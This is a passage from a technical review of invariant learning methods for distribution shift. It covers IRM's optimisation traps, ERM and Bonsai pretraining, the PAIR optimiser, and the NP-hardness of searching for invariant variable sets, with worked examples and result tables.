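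They then compared honest methods on the frozen features. IRM had higher average accuracy than ERM in 13 of 18 test environments, which suggests that its penalty is more useful on a small linear layer than on a whole network. But a version of ERM that corrected for differences in the environments' sizes did about as well. On DomainNet, which has the most test environments, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of IRM's in all six. Much of IRM's advantage may therefore have come from balancing the environments rather than from invariance.

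Their own method, DARE, whitens the features separately in each environment, transforming them to have the same variance and no correlation with one another. It then trains one linear classifier on the whitened features. DARE beat ERM by about three points in each environment of one collection, Office-Home, but lost by 3.6 points in one environment of another collection. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also supports whitening for linear classifiers trained on a network's features.

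### Language models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Cheng et al. (2026) write in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that IRM, REx and related methods were designed mainly for classifying images or tables, and that nobody had adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large language models by training a small set of added weights.

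*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the penalty stays active but can favor worse performance. It considers a REx-style penalty on two contexts, one with reliable training signals and one with noisy signals. If the losses are 0.1 in the reliable context and 0.5 in the noisy one, raising the first to 0.2 increases the average loss from 0.30 to 0.35 but reduces the variance from 0.04 to 0.0225. With a penalty weight of 10, the total objective falls from 0.70 to 0.575, so training can lower the objective by doing worse in the reliable context. The proposed remedy treats the reliable context's loss as a fixed reference in the penalty, so that the penalty can be reduced only by changing the noisy context's loss.

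## Training with the IRM penalty by gradient descent

IRM can fail because its objective has the wrong solution or because training does not find the right one. The original Colored MNIST helps to separate these problems. With 25% of the labels flipped, unlimited data and a large penalty weight, the predictor that minimises the IRMv1 objective relies almost entirely on the digit, so the objective is probably not the cause if a network does badly on this task. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) got a test accuracy of 54% when they applied the IRMv1 penalty from the start and 69% when they trained with ERM first.

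### Why the constraint set is not convex

For a linear predictor and squared error, IRM's constraint in each environment is a quadratic equation in the predictor's weights. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, its solutions form an ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid passes through the origin, because the zero predictor always satisfies the constraint. An invariant predictor has to lie on all the ellipsoids, and their intersection can have several separate pieces.

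In the first regression example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the two ellipses meet only at zero and at the right answer, X₁. The penalty is zero at both points but 125 halfway between them, at 0.5·X₁, so the set of zero-penalty solutions is not convex. Training can therefore end at different points depending on where it starts.

The more obvious penalty, the distance between the final predictor and the best one for each environment, is even harder to minimise. As the scale c of the effect X₂ shrinks towards zero, this penalty grows without limit, but it is zero at c = 0, the correct value. Gradient descent would therefore increase c and move away from it. Arjovsky and colleagues found that heavy regularisation of the regression did not fix this. The slope-based penalty they chose falls smoothly to zero in this example, but it is not convex in general.

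### A second minimum near zero

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows how this can trap training. Here X₁ is the digit bit, α = 0.25, and predictors are restricted to the form c·X₁, which ignores colour. Training only has to find c, and the correct value is 0.5.

In each environment the loss is ½(c² − c + 1) and its slope with respect to the multiplier is c² − c/2, so the IRMv1 objective is

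½(c² − c + 1) + λ(c² − c/2)².

Its derivative is

(c − ½)(1 − λc + 4λc²).

The first factor is zero at the right answer. If λ is above 16, the second factor is zero at two more points, c = (1 ± √(1 − 16/λ))/8. The smaller is a second minimum, and the larger is the top of the barrier between the two minima.

| Penalty weight λ | Second minimum | Objective there | Top of barrier | Objective there |
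|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | c = 0.010 | 0.497 | c = 0.240 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | c = 0.001 | 0.500 | c = 0.249 | 4.31 |
| 1,000,000 | c = 0.000001 | 0.500 | c = 0.250 | 3,907 |

The objective at the right answer is 0.375 for every λ. But if c starts below the top of the barrier, gradient descent with small steps ends at the second minimum. The loss pushes c up towards 0.5, but the penalty pushes it towards zero and is much stronger except very close to zero. The last row uses the penalty weight from the standard Colored MNIST recipe.

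A randomly initialised network typically starts with outputs close to zero, on the wrong side of the barrier. Zhang and colleagues plotted the penalties of IRMv1, REx and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, on another two-bit problem. All three penalties were low when outputs were near zero, which Zhang and colleagues say is why random initialisation works so badly.

The example does not fully explain an accuracy of 54%, because the sign of the predictor 0.001·X₁ is still right 75% of the time, even though the predictor has almost no confidence. An untrained network has the further problem that it cannot yet recognise digits. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on data with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and noise. The paper proves that,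 under its conditions, the network does not learn new features when trained from scratch with a heavy IRMv1 penalty.

### Training with ERM first

Without the penalty, the derivative in the example is c − ½, so ERM moves c to 0.5 from any starting point. Once c has passed the barrier, the penalty also pushes it towards 0.5. This is why practitioners usually begin with ERM or a weak penalty. The standard recipe for Colored MNIST uses the first 190 of its 500 epochs (passes through the data) for this warm-up.

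But a real network can also use colour, and ERM trains it to do so. As before, let a be the prediction when the digit bit is 1 and the colour agrees, and b the prediction when the colour disagrees. ERM gives a = 0.89 and b = −0.31, while the right answer is 0.5 for both. With λ = 1,000, the objective summed over the two training environments is 4.0 at the ERM solution, 0.75 at the right answer, and 13.5 at the midpoint between them.

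A narrow curved valley offers a way around. Along it, the objective is about 1.7 at a = 0.89 and b = 0, and 0.8 at a = 0.78 and b = 0.3. Gradient descent needs many small steps to follow the valley because its sides are steep. Even in the problem with only c, the curvature at the right answer is 1 for ERM and 501 for IRMv1 with λ = 1,000, so the largest stable step is about 500 times smaller for IRMv1.

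Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on Colored MNIST after 0 to 250 epochs of ERM, in steps of 50. They tried five penalty weights for each method and used the test data to choose the weight and when to stop training. All nine methods failed at every weight when trained from random initialization. ERM pretraining helped, but the best length differed between methods, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

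The table shows test accuracy for four of the penalties and for ERM. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and the calibration penalty comes from Wald and colleagues. The last two columns show results with Bonsai, a different way of preparing the network.

| Method | Random start | ERM first | Bonsai first | Bonsai first, features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
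| REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Calibration penalty | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

A network trained without colour reached 72.1%, the best result this network could be expected to give. IRMv1 came within about three points of that with the right amount of pretraining, but that amount would have been hard to find without access to the test data.

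Chen and colleagues' analysis helps explain why too little pretraining is harmful. They prove that ERM learns both features at once but learns the spurious feature faster when that feature predicts the label better. IRMv1 then mostly reweights what ERM has learned, so a digit feature that is still weak when the penalty begins will stay weak. On this account, more pretraining should help, so the analysis doesn't explain the losses that Zhang and colleagues saw after long pretraining. Memorisation is a plausible cause of those losses, because it makes the penalty vanish.

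### Starting from the right answer

Zhang and colleagues also started from a network that already relied on the digit, having trained it on images without the spurious colour. They then continued training on the coloured images with six different penalties, each at the largest weight they had considered. Test accuracy still declined as the network came to rely more on colour.

They suggest that the penalties either do not penalise solutions based on colour or are too weak to prevent them. The first explanation is unlikely for IRMv1 here, because the extra solutions that Kamath and colleagues found do not exist when 25% of labels are flipped. A weak penalty does not fully explain the network's drift either. In the two-bit problem with λ = 1,000, the best predictor has a ≈ 0.64 and b ≈ 0.44, so it uses some colour but still always predicts the label that the digit indicates. The network probably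 drifted because it could also memorise images.

### Preparing a richer set of features

If an invariance penalty is bad at creating features, another method can create them beforehand. Zhang and colleagues do this with the Bonsai algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM, and split the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimise the larger of its average losses on the two groups. Split the examples again according to its answers, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
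3. Train one final network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, using a shared set of features and a separate last layer for each.

On Colored MNIST, the first network relies on colour, so it misclassifies most images whose colour is misleading. Colour cannot help the second network with both the images the first classified correctly and those it misclassified, so the second network has to learn the digit. The final network contains both features, and training with the penalty only has to select between them.

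Bonsai improved on ERM pretraining for most of the penalties. When Zhang and colleagues froze the features and trained only the last layer, all six methods they tested this way reached accuracies of 68% to 70%. Freezing raised IRMv1's accuracy from 66.5% to 69.9%, which fits the finding that the penalty does not keep a network at a good solution.

To test whether Bonsai works only because the digit is the second feature a network learns, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the task in which the digit predicts the label better than colour does. PI, a method that assumes the second-easiest feature is the right one, fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0%, while IRMv1 on frozen Bonsai features scored 80.3%.

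They also tried Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supply the data for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing.

| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.2% | 68.5% |
| Bonsai with two rounds, features frozen | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Bonsai with three rounds, features frozen | 73.3% | 75.5% |

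Two rounds of Bonsai helped ERM about as much as it helped IRMv1, and the difference between the methods was well within the variation between runs. The improvement on Camelyon17 therefore came from better features, not from the invariance penalty. The third round made results worse because the features it added were less predictive, and the final network had to fit them into the same space.

Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues' view that ERM's features may already be good enough. IRMv1 reached only 70.7% on frozen ERM features, so Bonsai clearly helped. But Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the last layer partly on test data, while Zhang and colleagues used only the training hospitals. ERM's features could therefore contain enough information for an accurate classifier even if that classifier is hard to find from the training data.

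Chen and colleagues propose FeAT, a simpler successor to Bonsai. It trains one network throughout instead of starting a new one each round. In each round, it trains on the examples the network gets wrong to learn new features, and on those it gets right to retain old ones. They report that FeAT improved various invariance methods on Colored MNIST and six real-world datasets.

### When the loss and the penalty conflict

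Another group of remedies changes how training combines the loss and the penalty. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that added the REx penalty to IRMv1, Chen and colleagues also compared the gradient of the training loss with the gradients of seven penalties after ERM pretraining, and found that the loss gradient generally conflicted with the penalty gradients. Some conflict is unavoidable on Colored MNIST, because the digit-only predictor has a higher training loss than the ERM solution.

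The usual way to balance the loss and the penalty is to add them with a fixed weight, but this cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose that three predictors have losses of 0, 6 and 10 and penalties of 10, 6 and 0, respectively. The second is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on both counts and better on one, but no fixed weighting selects it. With weights of one half each, it scores 6 and the others score 5. Any other weights that sum to 1 leave its score at 6 and bring one of the others below 5.

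Their optimiser, called PAIR, adjusts the weights during training:

1. Train with ERM alone for a while.
2. At each later step, compute separate gradients for the training loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the REx penalty.
3. Combine the gradients using non-negative weights that add up to 1. Choose the weights that move the three values towards a preset balance without increasing the one that is furthest above its target.

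Under the default balance, the target IRMv1 penalty is 10¹⁰ times smaller than the training loss, and the target REx penalty is 10¹² times smaller. Computing three gradients for a large network takes a lot of computation, but using only the last layer's gradients to set the weights worked just as well on Colored MNIST.

With fixed weights, the combination of IRMv1 and REx scored 65.8% on the original Colored MNIST and 81.6% on the version with 10% of labels flipped. The PAIR optimiser raised these scores to 69.2% and 83.7% with the same penalties. REx alone scored 68.6% and 82.9%, less than a point below PAIR. Chen and colleagues still recommend keeping the IRMv1 penalty, because REx lost accuracy faster when they made the two training environments more similar.

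They also built a regression test in which Y = sin(X₁) + 1 and the second input, X₂, has no effect on Y. The two training environments covered different areas of the plane but overlapped for X₁ between −2 and 2. In this range, a predictor that had learned the causal relationship would not depend on X₂. With data drawn from two Gaussians, the predictions of IRMv1 and REx clearly depended on X₂, while PAIR's hardly did.

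The objective is unlikely to explain this result. X₁ determines Y exactly, so any function that fits all the training points has zero loss and zero penalty, however it uses X₂ elsewhere. PAIR probably did better because its training took a different path among such functions, and it may not do better on other problems. Its predictions were also far from perfect, with a mean squared error of about 0.32 over the whole square from −4 to 4, compared with about 0.44 for always predicting 1.

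### Smaller batches

Most studies of Colored MNIST computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compares this with using batches of about 1,000 images. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, which can help training escape a poor local minimum. The table gives the average accuracy over 19 test environments, in which colour indicates the wrong label from 5% to 95% of the time. It also gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments.

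| Method | Full batch: accuracy | Full batch: gap | Small batches: accuracy | Small batches: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| IRMv1 with a trainable final layer | 65.4% | 4.7 | 68.4% | 1.3 |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| REx | 67.4% | 3.8 | 68.4% | 1.7 |

IRM-Game gives each environment its own final predictor and averages them. With full batches, it looked better than IRMv1 in the usual test environment, where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, but worse in environments where colour indicates the wrong label less than 40% of the time. Small batches removed most of the differences between methods, so some published rankings may reflect training settings more than the methods.

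Factors other than noise may explain part of the gain from small batches. The full-batch runs made 500 updates, while the small-batch runs made almost 10,000 over 200 epochs. The settings were also retuned for small batches but kept at their original values for full batches. Three techniques for improving large-batch training raised the average accuracy of seven methods from 67.0% to at most 67.6%, compared with 68.4% for small batches. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.4%, so small batches closed only about a fifth of the gap between full-batch training and that network.

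### Penalties that remove a feature and penalties that shrink it

In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) study theoretically how strong a penalty must be to remove a spurious feature without also removing the invariant one. They consider a feature whose coefficient is the product of two weights, as in a network with one weight in each of two layers. They borrow their method from the physics of magnets, where a material's magnetisation can disappear at a critical temperature.

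In their model, a penalty on the square of the first weight sets the coefficient to exactly zero once the penalty's strength reaches

(a²/μ − μ)/γ.

Here a is the average product of the feature and the label, μ is the amount of ordinary weight decay, and γ measures how much the feature's relation to the label changes between environments. Suppose μ = 0.1. A spurious feature with a = 0.7 and γ = 1 disappears at a penalty strength of 4.8. A nearly invariant feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 remains up to a strength of 24, although it predicts the label less well. Any strength between these values removes only the spurious feature, but it also shrinks the coefficient of the nearly invariant one. At a strength of 5, that coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.26 if the feature has variance 1.

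A penalty on the square of the whole coefficient shrinks the coefficient steadily but never makes it exactly zero. The IRMv1 penalty is of this kind in the two-bit example when c, the coefficient on the digit, is near zero. The penalty is then roughly λc²/4 and holds c at about 1/λ, so it shrinks a feature that training should keep.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the predicted thresholds in small networks, including one trained on images made from MNIST. To get clean results, they gave some of the penalties the true value of γ. They acknowledge that a finite number of training environments cannot determine γ without further assumptions.

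*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* modifies the IRMv1 penalty. One version uses the largest penalty among artificial environments extrapolated from the training ones, and another adds the variance of the penalty across environments. This could help when the training environments are too similar, but it would not remove the trap near zero, because a zero predictor has no penalty in any environment, real or artificial.

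### How much better training recovers

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 fails from a random start mostly because of poor training, and careful preparation recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. Results on real data are much less favourable. Chen and colleagues tested PAIR on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with naturally occurring distribution shifts. Higher scores are better in every row.

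| Task and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1 and REx, fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images: accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Toxic comments: worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Land use from satellites: worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.0 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Wildlife photographs: average score per species | 30.8 | 15.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Wealth from satellites: worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
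| Treatments applied to cells: accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

The last two columns use the same penalties, so the difference between them comes from the optimiser. PAIR did better on all six tasks. On the tasks scored in points, it gained less than two points except in tumour detection, where results varied by about seven points between runs. Adding the REx penalty had a larger effect than changing the optimiser on four of the six tasks. PAIR still did worse than ERM on the wildlife and cell images.

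Small batches did not give IRMv1 an advantage on photographs either. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* reports that IRMv1 scored 72.5% at recognising smiles, against 72.4% for ERM, and did slightly worse than ERM on two datasets of objects and animals. The paper's method, BLOC-IRM, updates a separate predictor for each environment, averages the predictors, and trains the features with a penalty on the average. It beat ERM on all three tasks, but by one point or less.

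Better training cannot help when the exact solution is wrong, which can happen when few labels are flipped. Searching for an invariant set can also be NP-hard. Even with better training, settings must be chosen without seeing the test data. When Chen and colleagues chose them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRMv1 reached 9.9% accuracy on Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, no better than ERM. Also considering the penalties when choosing settings raised accuracy to 24.2%, less than half the accuracy of guessing.

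## The computational cost of searching for an invariant set

ICP avoids the difficulties of training a neural network because it tests every set of candidate variables directly. But each additional variable doubles the number of sets, so ten variables give 1,024 sets, 30 give about a billion and 50 about 10¹⁵. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, report that ICP took over half an hour with 25 variables. If the time keeps doubling, 30 variables would take at least 16 hours and 50 about 1,900 years.

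ICP can stop searching once the sets that have passed share no variable, because the output is then certain to be empty. But before it can return a variable as a cause, it has to reject every set that omits that variable, which is half of all the sets. Analysts can shorten the list of variables first, as Patel did in cutting 1,000 to ten. But ICP cannot recover a cause dropped at this stage, and its guarantee requires the true set of parents to be among those it tests.

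### An accurate estimator that tries every set

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EILLS, a linear method that looks for the most accurate invariant set instead of an intersection. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared error plus γ times a penalty. For each variable with a non-zero coefficient, EILLS averages the product of that variable and the prediction error within each environment. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these averages. It is zero only if the coefficients are the best ones for the selected variables in every environment.

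The penalty has to ignore variables that the predictor does not use. In the first regression example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the error of the causal predictor X₁ is the noise in Y. The average product of this error and X₂ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The penalty ignores these values while the coefficient on X₂ is exactly zero, but if the coefficient changes to 0.000001, the penalty jumps from 0 to about 10² + 20² = 500. Gradient descent cannot handle such jumps because the slope on either side does not reflect them, so the exact algorithm tries every set.

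EILLS has strong statistical guarantees, and its remaining obstacle is computing time. Fan and colleagues prove that, when there are few variables relative to the amount of data, its error shrinks at the best possible rate for linear regression. Two environments can be enough, provided that the best coefficients differ between them for every set of variables that includes one correlated with the causal predictor's error.

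### Finding an invariant set is NP-hard

In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid the exhaustive search. They reduced the task to deciding, from the exact variances and covariances in two environments, whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both.

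Checking one set is easy, since it takes only two regressions. Gu and colleagues prove that answering the question for all sets is NP-hard.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. For example, checking a completed large sudoku is much easier than filling it in. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would provide efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Finding such an algorithm would show that P and NP are the same class, which most experts doubt, but the question is still open.

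### Turning a logic puzzle into a regression problem

The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard since the 1970s. The puzzle has on-off switches and a list of clauses, such as "A is on, or B is on, or C is off", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every clause. Gu and colleagues translate any such puzzle into two covariance matrices for which an invariant set exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

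A puzzle might have two clauses, each about three different switches. Three switches have eight combinations of positions, and seven of them satisfy the clause. The translation creates 15 regression variables, one for each satisfying combination in each clause and one extra. Putting a combination's variable in the set means choosing that combination. Two of these variables clash if they belong to the same clause, or if their combinations have the same switch in different positions.

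In the first environment, the 15 variables are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with Y. Every regression coefficient is therefore 1, whichever set one chooses. An invariant set must also have coefficients of 1 in the second environment, where the numbers are:

- Every variable has variance 75.
- Variables that clash have covariance 1, and those that do not have covariance 0.
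- The extra variable has covariance ½ with each of the others.
- The covariance with Y is 76 for the extra variable and 75.5 for each of the others.

For all the coefficients to be 1, each selected variable's variance plus its covariances with the other selected variables must equal its covariance with Y. This gives two equations:

Ordinary variable: 75 + number of clashes + ½ (if the extra variable is in the set) = 75.5

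Extra variable: 75 + ½ × number of ordinary variables in the set = 76

The first equation holds only if the set includes the extra variable and no variables in it clash. The second then requires the set to contain exactly two ordinary variables. Since these two do not clash, they come from different clauses and their switch settings are consistent, so together those settings solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives two such variables.

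The same argument works for k clauses and uses 7k + 1 variables. A puzzle with 100 clauses, for example, becomes a regression problem with 701 variables, and writing down the matrices takes little time. An efficient way to detect invariant sets would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle efficiently.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Before this result, one might have existed but not yet been found. More data would not help, because the algorithm already has the exact covariances.

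Gu and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard even when the data identify the answer. The translation gives exactly one invariant set for each solution of the puzzle, so a puzzle with a single solution gives a problem with a single non-trivial invariant set. The proof relies on a randomised reduction, so an efficient algorithm for this version would solve every problem in NP with high probability rather than with certainty.

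Finding a close approximation to an invariant predictor is also hard. In the translated problems, if a predictor is close enough to an invariant one, rounding its coefficients to 0 or 1 recovers the invariant set. With d variables, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a squared error below 1/(20d) of the size of Y unless P = NP. That limit is 0.005% for 1,000 variables, but a more elaborate construction raises it to d^(−ε) for any fixed ε above zero. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 25% for a million variables.

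Gu and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable error in general. This is slightly too strong. The bound rules out a guarantee that the error will approach zero as the data accumulate, but not a guarantee of some fixed error, such as 10%, because d^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as d grows.

Sparse regression looks for a few useful variables among many, and finding the exact best subset is also NP-hard. But the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, is a convex problem with no false minima. It predicts well, and its error keeps falling with more data. Wrongly including an irrelevant variable in the lasso only adds a little noise to the estimates, whereas wrongly including an effect of the target in an invariance method biases the predictor, however large the sample.

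These worst-case results mean that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Those inputs may be as finely tuned as the matrices above, and real data may be much easier. Still, Gu and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard even if each variable is correlated with only a few others, or if every non-invariant set differs clearly between environments. Checking only small sets does not help in the worst case either. In the 701-variable problem, every invariant set has exactly 101 members, so testing all the smaller sets would not find one.

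### Limiting the size of the sets

Gu and colleagues propose a method that tests only sets of up to k variables. For each variable, it looks at all the sets of that size or smaller that contain the variable, and finds the one whose best predictions vary least between environments. This smallest variation becomes the variable's weight in a lasso-style penalty:

minimise ½ × average squared error + γ × sum of (weight × absolute coefficient)

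The budget k controls the amount of computation, and γ controls the strength of the penalty. With 100 variables and k = 2, there are 5,050 sets to check, compared with about 10³⁰ in an exhaustive search. The minimisation that follows is convex.

With unlimited data and a large enough γ, the method returns the causal predictor if every cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables. With k = 1, the method works when the causes are uncorrelated with one another but can fail when they are correlated. Suppose that Y = A + B + noise, where A and B have variance 1 and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Regressing Y on A alone then gives a coefficient of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, as does regressing Y on B alone. Both causes therefore get a positive weight, and a strong penalty removes them. Setting k = 2 fixes this, because the method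 then checks {A, B}, which is invariant.

### Between the causal and the most predictive solution

Intermediate values of γ can be useful for prediction. In an example from Gu and colleagues, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂ and X₃. All three inputs have variance 1, and Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1. When Y is regressed on one variable at a time, the coefficient on X₁ is 1 in both training environments. The coefficient on X₂ falls from 1.33 to 1, and the coefficient on X₃ falls from 1.33 to 0.5. With k = 1, the penalty weights are half of these differences: 0, 1/6 and 5/12. (The paper gives the last weight as 1/4, but its equations give 5/12.)

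The table shows the resulting predictors and their mean squared errors. In the "weaker" environment, X₂ = 0.4Y + noise and X₃ is unrelated to Y. In the "reversed" environment, the signs of both effects are the opposite of those in the second training environment.

| γ | Coefficients on X₁, X₂ and X₃ | Training | Weaker | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 3.49 |
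| 1 | 0.63, 0.63, 0 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.38, 0 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is ordinary regression on the pooled data, and the last is the causal predictor. As γ grows, the method first drops X₃, whose relation to Y changed more, and then gradually relies less on X₂. In the weaker environment, the intermediate predictors do better than either extreme. If the effects might reverse, the causal predictor is the safest choice.

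Gu and colleagues tried the method on the daily share returns of 100 large American companies. They predicted the return of one property company at a time from 199 variables, the other companies' returns that day and all 100 returns the day before, with k = 2. They trained on two periods of 100 days and scored each method on the worst of four later periods. For American Tower, their method explained 13% of the variation on average, and the best of four alternatives explained 5%. For Simon Property Group, it explained 5%, and all the alternatives did worse than always predicting zero. These are small successes, but the relationships between the shares changed a great deal between periods.

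Berarducci and colleagues also interpolate between ordinary regression and a limiting solution, using two environments and a closed formula that needs no search. At each penalty strength, the predictor minimises the worst error over a specified range of new environments. This guarantee requires little more than finite variances, but interpreting the limiting solution as causal requires the stronger conditions on how the environments differ.

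### Replacing the search with gradient descent

Wang, Hu and their co-authors avoid searching through sets by making stronger assumptions about how the environments arise. Their method, NegDRO, looks for a linear predictor with the same squared error in every environment. It minimises

largest error + γ × number of environments × (largest error − average error).

This is equivalent to Group DRO with negative weights allowed on some environments. The negative weights make the objective non-convex, so gradient descent could get stuck, as it can with the IRMv1 penalty. But Wang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The computation then grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

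Equal errors in two environments give only one equation, which would not normally determine many coefficients. It can do so here because of how the environments differ. Take the model with one cause and one effect, where Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, and suppose that the variances of X₁ and of the noise in X₂ both rise from 1 to 4. For a predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, the squared error rises by

3(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + 3b₂².

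A sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero, so the only predictor with equal errors is the causal one, with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.

Now suppose that the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the noise in X₂ falls from 4 to 1. The second term becomes −3b₂², and many predictors have the same error in both environments. One of them is X₁ + X₂/6, with an error of 0.83. The causal predictor has an error of 1, so NegDRO would select a wrong predictor, however large γ is.

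NegDRO also assumes that the whole system of variables is linear, that environments differ only in what they add to the inputs, and that the noise in Y has the same variance in every environment. But unlike EILLS, it allows hidden common causes of Y and the inputs.

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) avoid the search and use only one dataset. They assume that Y is a function of its causes plus independent noise, so the causal predictor's average squared error is the same whether its prediction is high or low. They penalize predictors that depart from this pattern. Other predictors can also follow it, however. For example, if all the variables are Gaussian, ordinary regression does so even when it uses effects of Y. The method therefore needs a further condition to identify the causal predictor.

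FAIR, a neural method that Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan introduced in 2024, makes weaker assumptions about the form of the relationships. It trains networks against each other, one to predict Y and others to find patterns left in its errors. It replaces the choice to include or exclude each variable with a random approximation that gradient descent can adjust. Gu and colleagues report that this works well in practice but is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

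*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* reports a test of FAIR on data from a computer-controlled light tunnel, where five of 11 variables cause the infrared reading. FAIR found none of the five, even after 10,000 training steps and more than 1,000 seconds. Eleven variables have only 2,048 subsets, so avoiding an exhaustive search saved nothing. The paper suggests that the random approximation was hard to optimise.

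### Searching without trying every set

Another approach keeps the search but rules out many sets at once. The mixed-integer programming paper gives each set a score based on how much its regression coefficients and error variance differ between environments. It then minimises a combination of prediction error, this score and the number of variables.

The exact version uses branch and bound:

1. Decide whether to include some of the variables, and leave the rest open.
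2. Let each open choice take any value between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. This gives a convex problem, and its solution is a lower bound on the objective for every set that agrees with the decisions so far.
3. If the bound is no better than the best set already found, discard all those sets without examining them.
4. Otherwise, decide about another variable and repeat.

An analyst who stops the search early can use the gap between the best set found and the lowest remaining bound to tell how far the answer could be from the optimum. The theorem of Gu and colleagues still applies, so no such algorithm can be fast on every input unless P = NP. The running time also rose rapidly with the number of variables.

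A faster version starts with one set and adds or removes a variable whenever that improves the objective. In simulations, it was about as accurate as the exact version, but on its own it cannot prove that its answer is the best.

The paper also speeds up the kind of search that ICP performs. For each variable, its method finds the most invariant set that excludes it. If even that set clearly varies between environments, the variable must be a cause. This takes one optimisation per variable instead of a test of every set. In large samples, the probability of returning any false cause stays below a chosen level.

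Comparing coefficients also detects changes that ICP's usual test can miss. In one of the paper's examples, the coefficient on a non-causal variable is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. But a single regression on the pooled data leaves errors with the same distribution in both environments, so ICP accepts the variable and returns no variables as causal.

If the noise in Y changes between environments, a score that includes the error variance penalizes even the true causes, as the REx penalty does. EILLS tolerates such changes in the noise.

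*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian invariant prediction, which gives a probability for each possible set of invariant variables instead of a single answer. Wu and colleagues prove that these probabilities concentrate on the true set as data accumulate, and do so faster when the environments differ more. The exact version has to consider every set, so they also provide an approximation for larger problems. They report that both versions were more accurate and scalable than existing methods.

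The mixed-integer programming paper found otherwise in simulations with ten environments and 500 observations in each. The exact Bayesian method rarely recovered the full set of causes, even with few variables. To keep the running time manageable, the paper limited ICP and the Bayesian method to the ten most promising variables, and EILLS to 15. ICP and EILLS still took more than ten seconds each. The number of causes grew with the number of variables. With 30 or more variables, there were more than ten causes, so neither ICP nor the Bayesian method could find them all. EILLS reached its limit at 40 variables. The add-or-remove version of the mixed-integer method needed no such limit and was the fastest method tested for problems with fewer than 50 variables.

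## Benchmarks and real data compared with ordinary training

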